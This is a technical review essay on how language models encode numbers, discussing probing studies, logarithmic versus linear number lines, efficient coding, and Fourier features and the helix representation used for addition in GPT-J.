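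This is good evidence about rough size. It is much weaker evidence that the exact value is missing. The MLP probes had the same target as the linear ones, log₂(x), and the logarithms of 375 and 376 differ by only 0.004. Training on squared error therefore gives a probe almost no reward for getting the last digit right. In a reply to this work, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, showed that a sinusoidal probe recovers exact integers from embedding tables far better than a log probe does. (Their numbers stop at 999, so this doesn't show that the hidden states for ten-digit numbers are equally exact.)

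The design of a nonlinear probe can matter a great deal. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama 2 7B series of numbers to continue and tried to read the next number before the model had written any of it. They used one network to pick the order of magnitude and another to estimate the value divided by that power of ten. The first network was right more than 90 percent of the time, and the combination clearly outperformed a plain MLP probe. Reading a number before the model writes it is harder in one respect, because a model that writes digit by digit has not yet had to determine the number's length.

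### One probe for 580 and 5.7 × 10²

In Zhu and colleagues' data, a longer numeral is always a larger number. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (EACL 2026) remove this link in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* by mixing notations. For example, 5.7 × 10² takes more characters than 580 but is smaller. They generated 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from 2 to 9 digits, rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation, and asked seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which number was larger.

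As before, the probes were ridge regressions predicting log₂(x), here from the hidden state at the last token of each numeral. In scientific notation that token is the exponent, so the order of magnitude is available from the start, but attention has to bring in information about the mantissa, such as 5.7, from earlier tokens.

A single probe worked for both notations, reaching an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3 percent in the best layer of Mistral 7B. A probe that detected only the order of magnitude would have a median error of about 58 percent, so this one must also use the leading digits.

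Yuchi and colleagues then turned to real text, using 5,000 numerals from scientific papers. The median error of the Mistral 7B probe rose to 19.06 percent, and R² fell to 0.51, which is low enough that some guesses must have been very far off. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may encode numbers along different directions depending on their role in a paper, such as a temperature, a p-value or a section number.

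They also warn against relying on the 2.3 percent figure, because they think the probe reaches this precision only by overfitting to a very specific prompt format. Every number it is given appears in the question "Which is larger, a or b?", so it can use anything that correlates with size in that one sentence. Testing on unseen numbers doesn't reveal this, because the test prompts have the same wording.

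Even within the synthetic data, the probes transferred poorly. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had 0.34 on decimals. This makes the single probe for both notations less impressive than it first seems. Suppose the model had one direction for the size of decimals and a different one for the size of numbers in scientific notation, with each direction inactive for the other kind. A linear probe trained on both kinds could simply add the two directions together and read either. Its success therefore doesn't require a common magnitude line. (The transfer scores don't rule one out either. A probe with the right direction but the wrong constant would also lose R².)

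### What an error of 2.3 percent means for 375

For the number 375, a median error of 2.3 percent is about 9 in either direction, so roughly half of the guesses for numbers of this size would fall between 367 and 383.

That accuracy is enough to tell 375 from 580, and it should be enough for many closer pairs. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, two such guesses would put 375 and 400 in the right order about 90 percent of the time, but 375 and 376 only 52 percent of the time.

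Comparing two numbers by guessing each one separately worked less well than the median error of 2.3 percent suggests. Yuchi and colleagues found that these comparisons became less accurate in all seven models once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and were no better than chance once they were within about 15 percent. The 2.3 percent figure comes from the best layer of one model, and a median doesn't reflect occasional large errors, which can reverse a close comparison.

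Addition requires more precision. To distinguish 375 from other integers, a readout has to be within 0.5 of it. That is an error of 0.13 percent, about 17 times smaller than the probe's 2.3 percent. A model that had only the probe's reading and mistook 375 for 384 would compute 375 + 231 as 615 instead of 606. The hundreds digit would be right, but the other two would have to come from another source. The error is much larger for longer numbers, since 2.3 percent of 375 million is more than 8 million.

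### Right inside, wrong in the answer

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a linear probe with a yes-or-no output, to predict directly from the hidden state at the end of the question whether the first number is larger. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the models' own answers, before and after two kinds of further training. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

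| Model | Classifier on hidden state | Model's answer | Answer after ordinary fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
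| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

When the two numbers were in different notations, the classifier was right for well over 90 percent of the pairs in every model, while the models themselves answered 50 to 70 percent correctly. The same models reliably answered correctly when both numbers were in the same notation. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, answered 94 percent of the mixed pairs correctly, but outsiders can't probe its hidden states.

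For close pairs, the classifier was generally more accurate than a comparison of two size readouts, and much more accurate in four of the seven models. Another probe at the end of the question, trained to predict log₂(a/b), also did better than the two separate readouts. Yuchi and colleagues infer that the four models with the larger accuracy gap carry out the comparison internally. But in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) could decode nearly every arithmetic quantity they looked for, and they warn that decodability alone overstates what a model uses in its computation.

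Part of the gap between the classifier's performance and that of the models' answers comes from the test's setup. The classifier learned from 8,000 labelled examples, while the models had a single worked example in the prompt. Some models picked up the wrong pattern from that example. Llama 2 7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's two numbers, it switched to the other position. This looks more like misunderstanding the task than failing to retrieve a known size.

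Up to five examples helped every model, but the small models stayed near chance on numbers within about 7 percent of each other. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs used to train the classifier raised the models' average accuracy to 91.6 percent, closing most of the gap with the classifier.

### Training on the probe's loss

If a model's internal comparison were clearer, would its answers improve? Yuchi and colleagues tested this by adding the classifier's error to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises:

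total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

They attached the classifier nine tenths of the way through the network, so that training also adjusted the layers before it. Average accuracy rose from 91.61 to 94.83 percent, a gain of 3.22 points over ordinary fine-tuning. (The paper's abstract calls this a gain over the base models, but those averaged only 57.33 percent.)

Almost half of the total gain came from one model, the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen. Llama 2 7B gained the equivalent of two questions out of 1,600, and Llama 3.1 8B lost ten.

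Yuchi and colleagues take the result as evidence that better internal knowledge causes better answers, but extra training on the same task is a simpler explanation. The classifier's label is the answer to the question, so the added term trains the model on that task at a second point in the network. This would help whether or not the model has a magnitude line. They also tried adding the size probe's error, which brought no improvement, presumably because size was already so easy to read in these prompts. The experiment therefore ties the answers to an internal ranking much more than to an internal scale of size. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never changed a hidden state while a model was answering. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) have since done so in Qwen2.5 7B, and report in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that the model compares two numbers using one magnitude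 direction for each.

Among the seven models, those whose first three layers gave better probe results tended to answer more accurately, even though probes on such early layers are still poor. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that sizes which become readable only near the top of the network come too late to help with the answer. This is weak evidence at best, because there are only seven models and they come from different families.

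### Sizes with units

Yuchi and colleagues left out units, which can make the smaller number the larger quantity, as with 5 miles and 50 metres. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart but dropped sharply when they were close.

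Among pairs of lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained 2 percent of the variation in how strongly Qwen3 4B preferred one length over the other. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 percent. In "110 cm or 1.2 m", the numeral cue favors 110 cm and the unit cue favors 1.2 m, so a model that relies on these cues can choose the wrong length even if it encodes the size of both 110 and 1.2 accurately.

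## Is the number line linear or logarithmic?

Zhu and colleagues' probes don't establish how numbers are spaced along the line. Two studies measure the spacing more directly, from the hidden states of numbers of very different sizes, and both find it close to logarithmic. But the numbers they chose make it hard to tell whether the hidden states place numbers on a line by size or encode the numeral's length and first digits.

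### The number line in people

The idea of a compressed line comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical quantities. Under Weber's law, from 1834, the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the quantity. Someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 110 can also barely tell 1,000 grams from 1,100. A logarithmic inner scale would explain this, because equal ratios span equal lengths on it. For numbers, the fraction is about 10 to 25 percent.

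People show similar effects when they compare written digits. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) lists three. People compare 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2 (the distance effect), and 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9 (the size effect). They are also faster when the ratio between the numbers is larger. The distance effect would also appear on a linear number line, but the size effect requires either a compressed line or noise that grows with the number.

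Young children and adults with little formal education tend to space numbers logarithmically when placing them along a physical line. Education moves people towards even spacing, although logarithmic compression persists when they estimate or work with large numbers.

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for these effects in language models, using the similarity between two number vectors as a stand-in for response time. They found human-like patterns in models of several architectures. Hu and colleagues later repeated the test with the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences from different tasks. The distance and ratio effects fitted almost perfectly in BERT, an early Google model, and in Qwen2.5-Math. The size effect held throughout in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared only in sentences about one number being bigger than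 another, not in those about one being smaller. The size effect best distinguishes a logarithmic line from a linear one, but it was the least reliable of the three, and the test covered only a small range of numbers.

### Numbers near powers of ten

*Number Representations in LLMs*, by AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, covers a far wider range. (The first name on the paper, H. V. AlquBoj, combines the first authors' names.) They took numbers from groups around powers of ten (1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on). Each prompt held three random numbers, each followed by an equals sign and a copy of itself, and then the number x followed only by an equals sign. They kept the cases in which the model then wrote x, and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. This position is one step after the numeral, where the model is about to repeat it.

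Next they reduced each hidden state to one coordinate. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the states vary most, without any information about the numbers' values. If the coordinates follow the order of the numbers, their rank correlation ρ with the numbers is 1. For the spacing, AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged the coordinates within each group, which gives one position mᵢ per power of ten, and fitted the gaps between neighbouring positions:

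mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ ≈ α·βⁱ

The scaling index β is the factor by which the gaps grow. On a linear line, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line all the gaps are equal and β is 1. Values in between correspond to powers of x. A line with g(x) = √x, for instance, has a β of about 3.2. (In one place the paper fits the positions themselves instead of the gaps. That can't be what they meant, because a β of 1 would then put every group at the same point.)

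For each model, the table gives the layer where the main direction accounts for the largest share of the variance. The last three columns show results from a control with strings of random letters, at that control's own best layer.

| Model | Layer | ρ | β | Share of variance | Letters: ρ | Letters: β | Letters: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.24 |
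| Pythia 2.8B | 8 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 4 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Every β for numbers lies between 0.54 and 1.33, close to the logarithmic value of 1 and far from the linear value of 10. Some of the lines are even more compressed than a logarithmic one. With Pythia's β of 0.54, each gap between successive powers of ten is about half the one before. If that pattern continued forever, all the numbers above 100 would fit into a stretch only 1.2 times as long as the one from 10 to 100.

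Llama 3.1 8B is the exception. Its ρ of 0.41 means that the numbers are barely in order, so their spacing doesn't mean much. The tokeniser may be the cause. It splits 9981 into "998" and "1", so the token just before the equals sign is the same as for the number 1, and the model's result comes from the earliest layer in the table, where attention has had little opportunity to combine the two tokens. Llama 3.2 1B splits numbers in the same way and is well ordered at layer 4.

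### What length alone would produce

The letter strings, which match the numbers' lengths in tokens, test whether length alone could produce such a line. In Pythia and Mistral they also line up well, with a ρ of 0.89. Pythia compresses them almost exactly as much as numbers, with a β of 0.53 for letter strings and 0.54 for numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues put more weight on the share of the variance, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for numbers as for letters. This suggests that length doesn't fully explain the line for numbers. But the study defines a logarithmic line by order and compression, and letter strings show both in at least two of the six models.

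The choice of numbers makes the problem worse than the control suggests. Suppose a hidden state recorded only how many digits a number has. The group around 1,000 has 19 three-digit numbers and 21 four-digit numbers, for an average of 3.5 digits; the group around 10,000 averages 4.5. The average rises by one from each group to the next, so β would be almost exactly 1. With groups up to 10,000, ρ would be 0.97. Such a model would match the best results in the table.

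### A line fitted to the values

The same study used partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction whose coordinates vary most closely with a target. The target was x itself or, for letters, the string read as a base-26 number. Each layer in the table is the one with the highest R².

| Model | Layer | ρ | β | R² | Letters: ρ | Letters: β | Letters: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
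| Pythia 2.8B | 1 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 17 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 0.88 | 14.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Now β runs from 1.15 to 14.87, and Mistral has gone from almost perfectly logarithmic to beyond linear, though the standard deviation of 8.28 makes the exact figure unreliable. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that PLS distorts the spacing because it fits the line to the values, while PCA preserves it.

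PLS can pull the measured spacing towards the scale of its training targets. Suppose the hidden states for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 form four unrelated clusters, each equally far from all the others, so that there is no number line. PLS with one component would weight each cluster by how far its value lies from the average value, and the four clusters would come out perfectly spaced on a linear scale, with a β of 10. Trained on log x instead, it would give a β of 1. The pull isn't always that strong. The letter strings' targets grow 26-fold with each added letter, but their β still stayed between 0.88 and 1.62. If anything, the β of 2.62 or less in four of the six models is mild evidence for compression, since the method was pulling towards 10.

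The main PCA direction accounts for 31 to 60 percent of the variance, so the analysis discards a large part of what distinguishes the numbers. It also uses averaged states, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that averages can fall near a line even when the individual states behind them don't.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested real facts by asking two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. When they applied PLS to the state at the question mark in Llama 3.1 8B, birth years were in fairly good order (ρ = 0.84), with a β of 0.50, which they read as strong compression. Populations were less orderly (ρ = 0.63), and in Llama 3.2 1B the birth years weren't in order at all (ρ = 0.03). The β of 0.50 is hard to interpret because this test divided the answers into four equally sized groups from lowest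 to highest instead of grouping them by powers of ten, so a β of 1 no longer means logarithmic spacing.

### Distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* uses representational similarity analysis rather than picking out a direction. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers (1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000) into five sentences, averaged the five hidden states at the numeral's last token, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. The main analysis covers the upper half of each network. Cacioli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

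In the best layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with |log x − log y|, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 with |x − y|. When Cacioli fitted the distances directly, R² was 0.83 to 0.88 for the logarithmic scale and 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear scale. The logarithmic scale matched better in all 16 upper layers of both Llama and Mistral 7B Instruct, whether distance was measured by angle or by length. Cacioli later added Qwen 2.5 7B, where the logarithmic scale also matched better in all 14 upper layers, though the correlations were lower, reaching at most 0.79 before the final layer. The base version of Llama 3, which has no instruction training, had a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithmic distance, so ordinary pretraining is enough to produce the pattern.

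Cacioli also fitted distances of the form |xᵖ − yᵖ|, where p = 1 gives a linear scale and p near 0 gives a nearly logarithmic one. The best-fitting p was about 0.01, which corresponds to a β of 1.02 on AlQuabeh and colleagues' index, very close to the 1.05 that PCA gave for Mistral.

Zhu, Dai and Sui's probe had log₂(x) as its target, so their result doesn't conflict with this one about spacing. The paper nevertheless describes them as having found a linear encoding and presents its own result as resolving the conflict. Cacioli also concedes that rank correlations can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth kinds of compression.

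This could reflect the numbers' size or, again, their length. Cacioli attributes 55 to 63 percent of the variance to log-magnitude and 8 to 15 percent to digit count, but these are partial R² values. Each is a share of the variance that the other variable leaves unexplained, so they shouldn't be read as parts of one total. The two variables overlap heavily. Among these 26 numbers, differences in digit count have a correlation of 0.80 with differences in log x. If the percentages come from the best-fitting layers, digit count alone would account for roughly two thirds of the variance. Log-magnitude still adds a good deal to that, though the same can't be said for the numbers near powers of ten.

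Token frequency is another possible explanation, since small numbers are much more common than large ones. Cacioli tested this with 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency. The distances between the nouns correlated with their meanings (0.41 to 0.66) but hardly at all with their frequencies.

### The trouble with round numbers

Of the 17 numbers from 10 up, 16 end in a zero. Apart from 15 and 150, every number in the set is determined by its first digit and how many zeros follow. A model could therefore produce much of this pattern with something like scientific notation, storing a leading digit and a length, without any line that places 375 between 374 and 376. If the vectors for the digits 1 to 9 are in compressed order, then 200, 300, 500 and 700 would inherit that order from their first digits. Controlling for digit count doesn't remove this effect, because those four numbers all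 have three digits. Numbers such as 410, 450 and 490, which share both a length and a first digit, would be a much better test.

String similarity is a related concern. Marjieh and colleagues found that it was mixed with numerical distance in both the models' embeddings and their similarity ratings. Context reduced this mixing but did not eliminate it. Digit count is only a rough proxy for string similarity.

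In Cacioli's companion paper on categorical perception, log distance had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.44 with the hidden-state distances for 13 values between 70 and 130, even in the best layer of each of the six models. When Cacioli added a fixed amount to the predicted distance for every pair on opposite sides of 100, the correlation rose to between 0.32 and 0.68. Log distance did better around 10, but the step from 9 to 10 was still 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the steps around it, with no such jump at 15. Llama 3 also has the jump, although it tokenizes both 9 and 10 as single tokens. A logarithmic line can thus largely determine the distance between 3 and 700 but matter little between 85 and 115.

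Periodic features remain untested in this work. Cacioli planned to search for leftover periodicity if all three spacings (linear, logarithmic and power) fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20 in most layers. The lowest R² was 0.68, so the search never took place. (The paper's abstract describes this 0.68 as a rank correlation.) These fits are not evidence against periodic features, because even an R² of 0.88 leaves 12 percent of the variance unexplained. Round numbers are also a poor test, since a wave with period 10 has the same value at 20, 30 and 700 and so adds nothing to the distances between them.

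### Why would training compress the line?

The usual explanation is efficient coding, an idea from neuroscience. Suppose a system has a line of fixed length on which to place numbers, with the same amount of noise everywhere. It can then tell apart only so many positions. To convey as much information as possible, it should use all of them equally often, which means giving more room to common numbers. The slope of the line at x should match how often x occurs:

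g′(x) ∝ p(x)

If the frequency p(x) falls off as 1/x, adding up these slopes gives g(x) = log x.

Numbers in text come fairly close to this. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that their frequency falls off as x to the power −0.77. The paper counts any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 as close enough to 1 for the line to be approximately logarithmic, which is a generous range. Under the formula above, an exponent of 0.77 gives g(x) = x⁰·²³, which compresses numbers less than a logarithm does. On a line from 1 to 1,000, it would put 100 49 percent of the way along, compared with 10 percent on a linear line and 67 percent on a logarithmic one. Cacioli measured a power of 0.01, so the models compress numbers more than this simple account predicts. One reason the paper suggests is that numbers share the hidden state with everything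 else the model represents, which would favour packing them tightly.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) also derive an efficient code for numbers in an idealised system that stores a single value. They describe this code as a prediction that the models only partly match.

If the explanation is right, models trained on text with more large numbers should have less compressed lines. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, using nine base models whose training data is documented. They counted how often each integer up to 10,000 appears in each corpus and measured β with PCA. Flatter frequencies went with a larger β, as predicted. But the nine models come from only four corpora, so the result rests on four frequency curves, and corpora differ in many other ways. They also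 found that models with less compressed lines were better at comparing numbers, so strong compression doesn't seem to help with that task. The decisive experiment would be to change how often each number occurs in a text and then train models on it. Cacioli lists the lack of such an experiment as a limitation.

Number frequencies in real text don't follow a smooth curve. For example, people write 100 far more often than 97. Fu and colleagues replaced every number token in a training corpus with a random draw that preserved the overall number frequencies, and periodic features still appeared. The same frequencies that might compress the number line also push the model towards periodic features, an effect that a smooth power law leaves out.

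The comparison with people is weaker for noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, used the same data to measure how much the hidden state for each number varies across the five sentences. In animals and people, variability grows in proportion to the quantity, so Cacioli tested whether the spread grows as x to the power 1. It shrank slightly instead, with powers of −0.03 to −0.05 over the whole hidden state and −0.09 to −0.21 along the main direction. But 1 looks like the wrong prediction here, because constant noise on a logarithmic line already makes errors proportional to the number. The human-like power would therefore be 0, and the models are near it over the whole hidden state. They depart from it along the main direction, where a power of −0.19 means that the spread for 1,000 is about a quarter of the spread for 1. Cacioli links the decrease to common numbers appearing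 in more varied contexts, though the estimates are rough with five sentences per number.

### One curve, two readouts

Much of the debate over linear and logarithmic encodings assumes that numbers lie on a straight line in the hidden state space and that only their spacing is in question. On a straight line, a linear probe can recover only one of the two scales correctly. If the hidden state encoded only log x, the best linear probe for x would reach a correlation of about 0.87 for numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, but it would be systematically wrong at both ends and in the middle of the range.

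If a model represents numbers along a curve instead of a straight line, linear probes can recover both x and log x exactly. For example, as x goes from 1 to 1000, one coordinate of a state might rise from 0 to 10 in proportion to log x, while another rises from 0 to 1 in proportion to x. Plotted in the plane, the numbers form a curve that is nearly flat at first and then bends upwards. A probe can read either coordinate, yet PCA and distance comparisons would both find a logarithmic line, because the first coordinate contributes most of the distance. The numbers 1 and 10 are 3.3 apart, while 910 and 920 are 0.02 apart. Noise would make x harder to recover than log x, because the x coordinate has a smaller range. Linear probes can recover more functions of x from a curve that bends through more dimensions.

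A successful linear probe for x or log x therefore doesn't show whether the geometry is linear or logarithmic. Cacioli's linear probe for log x fitted perfectly in every layer, but with only 26 numbers it would have fitted any other labels just as well.

Sasaki and colleagues made a fairer comparison in Qwen3 4B, with thousands of examples and a separate test set. They tried to use the same hidden state to decode the difference between two lengths, both on a logarithmic scale and in ordinary units. The logarithmic difference was substantially easier to decode. But the lengths ranged from a thousandth of a millimetre to nearly 10,000 kilometres, and over such a range the few largest lengths dominate any fit in metres.

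There is good evidence that number lines in language models are curved. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B counts characters from 1 to 150 and describes the averaged states as a helix-like curve in three dimensions. Kumar and colleagues compared candidate shapes for arithmetic quantities, and wherever the evidence was strong, it favoured a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the value.

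Individual neurons fit this picture, including in models much larger than 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues recorded MLP neurons in 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found some in every model that closely track a number's size. They first ranked the neurons by linear correlation with the number, which picked out only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls. They then used a quadratic fit, which can also detect a peak, and found hundreds or thousands of neurons in every model that respond most to some number in the middle of the range. Such neurons were common among the top 30 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent there in Qwen. Neurons that peak at different numbers push the hidden states off a straight line.

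## Can one hidden state carry both digits and magnitude?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B combine both encodings in one vector. They describe a number's hidden state as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The line gives the number's size, and the circles give its position within repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 integers. If they are right, linear probes for size and circular probes for digits can both work on the same vector. It is less clear that the circles represent digits, especially the tens digit.

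### Periodic features

Researchers look for periodic features with a Fourier transform, which splits a series of values into waves. They take the hidden states for 0, 1, 2 and so on, treat each entry's values across these integers as a series, and average the strength of each wave over all entries. A peak at period 10 means that part of the hidden state repeats every ten integers.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, gave an early account of how such waves could produce an exact answer. They trained GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on additions and looked at how its layers changed the scores of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raised the score of every even number, and a wave with period 520 raised the scores of a wide range of numbers around 108. The fast waves pick out one number within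 that range, so the slow wave doesn't have to peak exactly at 108. Together, the five strongest waves gave 108 the highest score. Experiments with frequency filters support these separate roles for slow and fast waves.

The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All four fit the units digit, because any quantity that depends only on that digit is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. If a model placed the units digits evenly on a single circle, only the peak at 10 would appear. The other peaks suggest a more complex encoding, such as several circles or a separate direction for each digit.

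A peak doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the digit. Fu and colleagues prove this with a vector that has a single entry:

e(n) = A·(units digit of n) + B·(n without its units digit)

For 375, the second bracket is 37. The strength of the waves with period 10 and its overtones depends only on A. If B is tiny, the numbers fall into ten separate bands, one per units digit, and a linear classifier reads them perfectly. If B is large, the bands mix and the classifier does little better than guessing, although the waves are as strong as before. With A = 1 and B = 10, the entry is n itself, which is a number line. Something similar happens in trained models. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but linear probes could not read the units digit from the LSTM. A model therefore has to encode size and digits in different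 directions for a linear readout to recover both.

### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, because its MLPs are simple. GPT-J represents each integer up to 361 as a single token. They ran the model on the integers from 0 to 359 and examined the hidden states after the first block.

The Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. PCA also showed a line, but with a sharp break at 100, so the main analysis covers only 0 to 99. Over that range, in this one model, the first principal component was almost linear in the number. A logarithmic encoding would curve strongly, because the numbers below 10 would take up half the distance from 1 to 99. The break at 100 resembles the extra distance that Cacioli found between two-digit and three-digit numbers in other models.

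To cover both findings, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a formula for the hidden state of a number a:

h = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values calculated from the number, without using the model. C is a matrix with one column for each value, and each column is a direction in the hidden state.

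They fitted C separately at each layer, using the hidden states at the first number in additions such as 47 + 12. They first reduced these states to 100 dimensions with PCA. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the reduced states from B(a), and reversed the PCA step to map this matrix back to directions in the full hidden state. Most of the fitted directions were close to perpendicular, and the circles tended to be larger for longer periods. Patching experiments on addition showed that the fitted helix affected the model's answers, whereas a helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no effect.

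The period-100 circle is the weakest part of the proposal. A spectrum of 360 numbers can't have a peak at exactly 100, since the nearest available periods are 90 and 120, and a jump at 100 produces strong slow waves by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of slow waves for other reasons, but they included period 100 because those waves were strong and because people write numbers in base 10. They also report that the direction for the period-100 sine overlaps with the direction for the line. This is unsurprising, because from 0 to 99 that sine has a correlation of −0.78 with a, so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

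*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", wave patterns that PCA can produce from data that merely change smoothly. They appear at several frequencies, and the slowest explain the most variance. The large period-100 circle in GPT-J could partly be a phantom oscillation, produced by a gently curved number line that a sine and a cosine happen to fit. Smoothness can't explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because those waves change sharply from one integer to the next.

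### The number 47 on the helix

The table shows B(a) for 47, 48 and 57. For 47, the angle is 7 × 36 = 252 degrees on the period-10 circle and 47 × 3.6 = 169.2 degrees on the period-100 circle.

| Entry | 47 | 48 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 47 | 48 | 57 |
| cos, period 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| sin, period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cos, period 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| sin, period 5 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.59 |
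| cos, period 10 | −0.31 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| sin, period 10 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| cos, period 100 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| sin, period 100 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.43 |

Suppose a hidden state follows the formula exactly. A linear probe can choose weights that give 1 for the first column of C and 0 for all the others, and its output for this number is 47. A circular probe for the units digit can instead keep only the two period-10 columns. It gets the point (−0.31, −0.95), whose angle of 252 degrees corresponds to the digit 7. Both probes are exactly right about the same vector. This works as long as no column that either probe needs is a mixture of the others. (The sine with period 2 is 0 for every integer, so its column never matters.)

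The numbers 47 and 57 share six of their nine entries and differ only in the line and the slowest circle. If a model misjudges the rough size but keeps the fast circles, it will be wrong by exactly 10. When GPT-J answered an addition with a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether forgotten carries caused these errors, but answers that were 10 too low were no more likely to come from sums with a carry out of the units. They suspect the last step instead, because the model's output scores also rise and fall with period 10 and so favour answers 10 away from the correct one.

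Combining the two encodings also solves a precision problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but adding two numbers by adding their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent of those sums right. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the line's estimate gives the exact number only a quarter of the time. When the units digit is known, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the number, which it is 99.8 percent of the time. For example, if the estimate is 45.2 and the units digit is 7, the number is 47, because that is the closest number ending in 7.

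### Why PCA and distances favour one encoding

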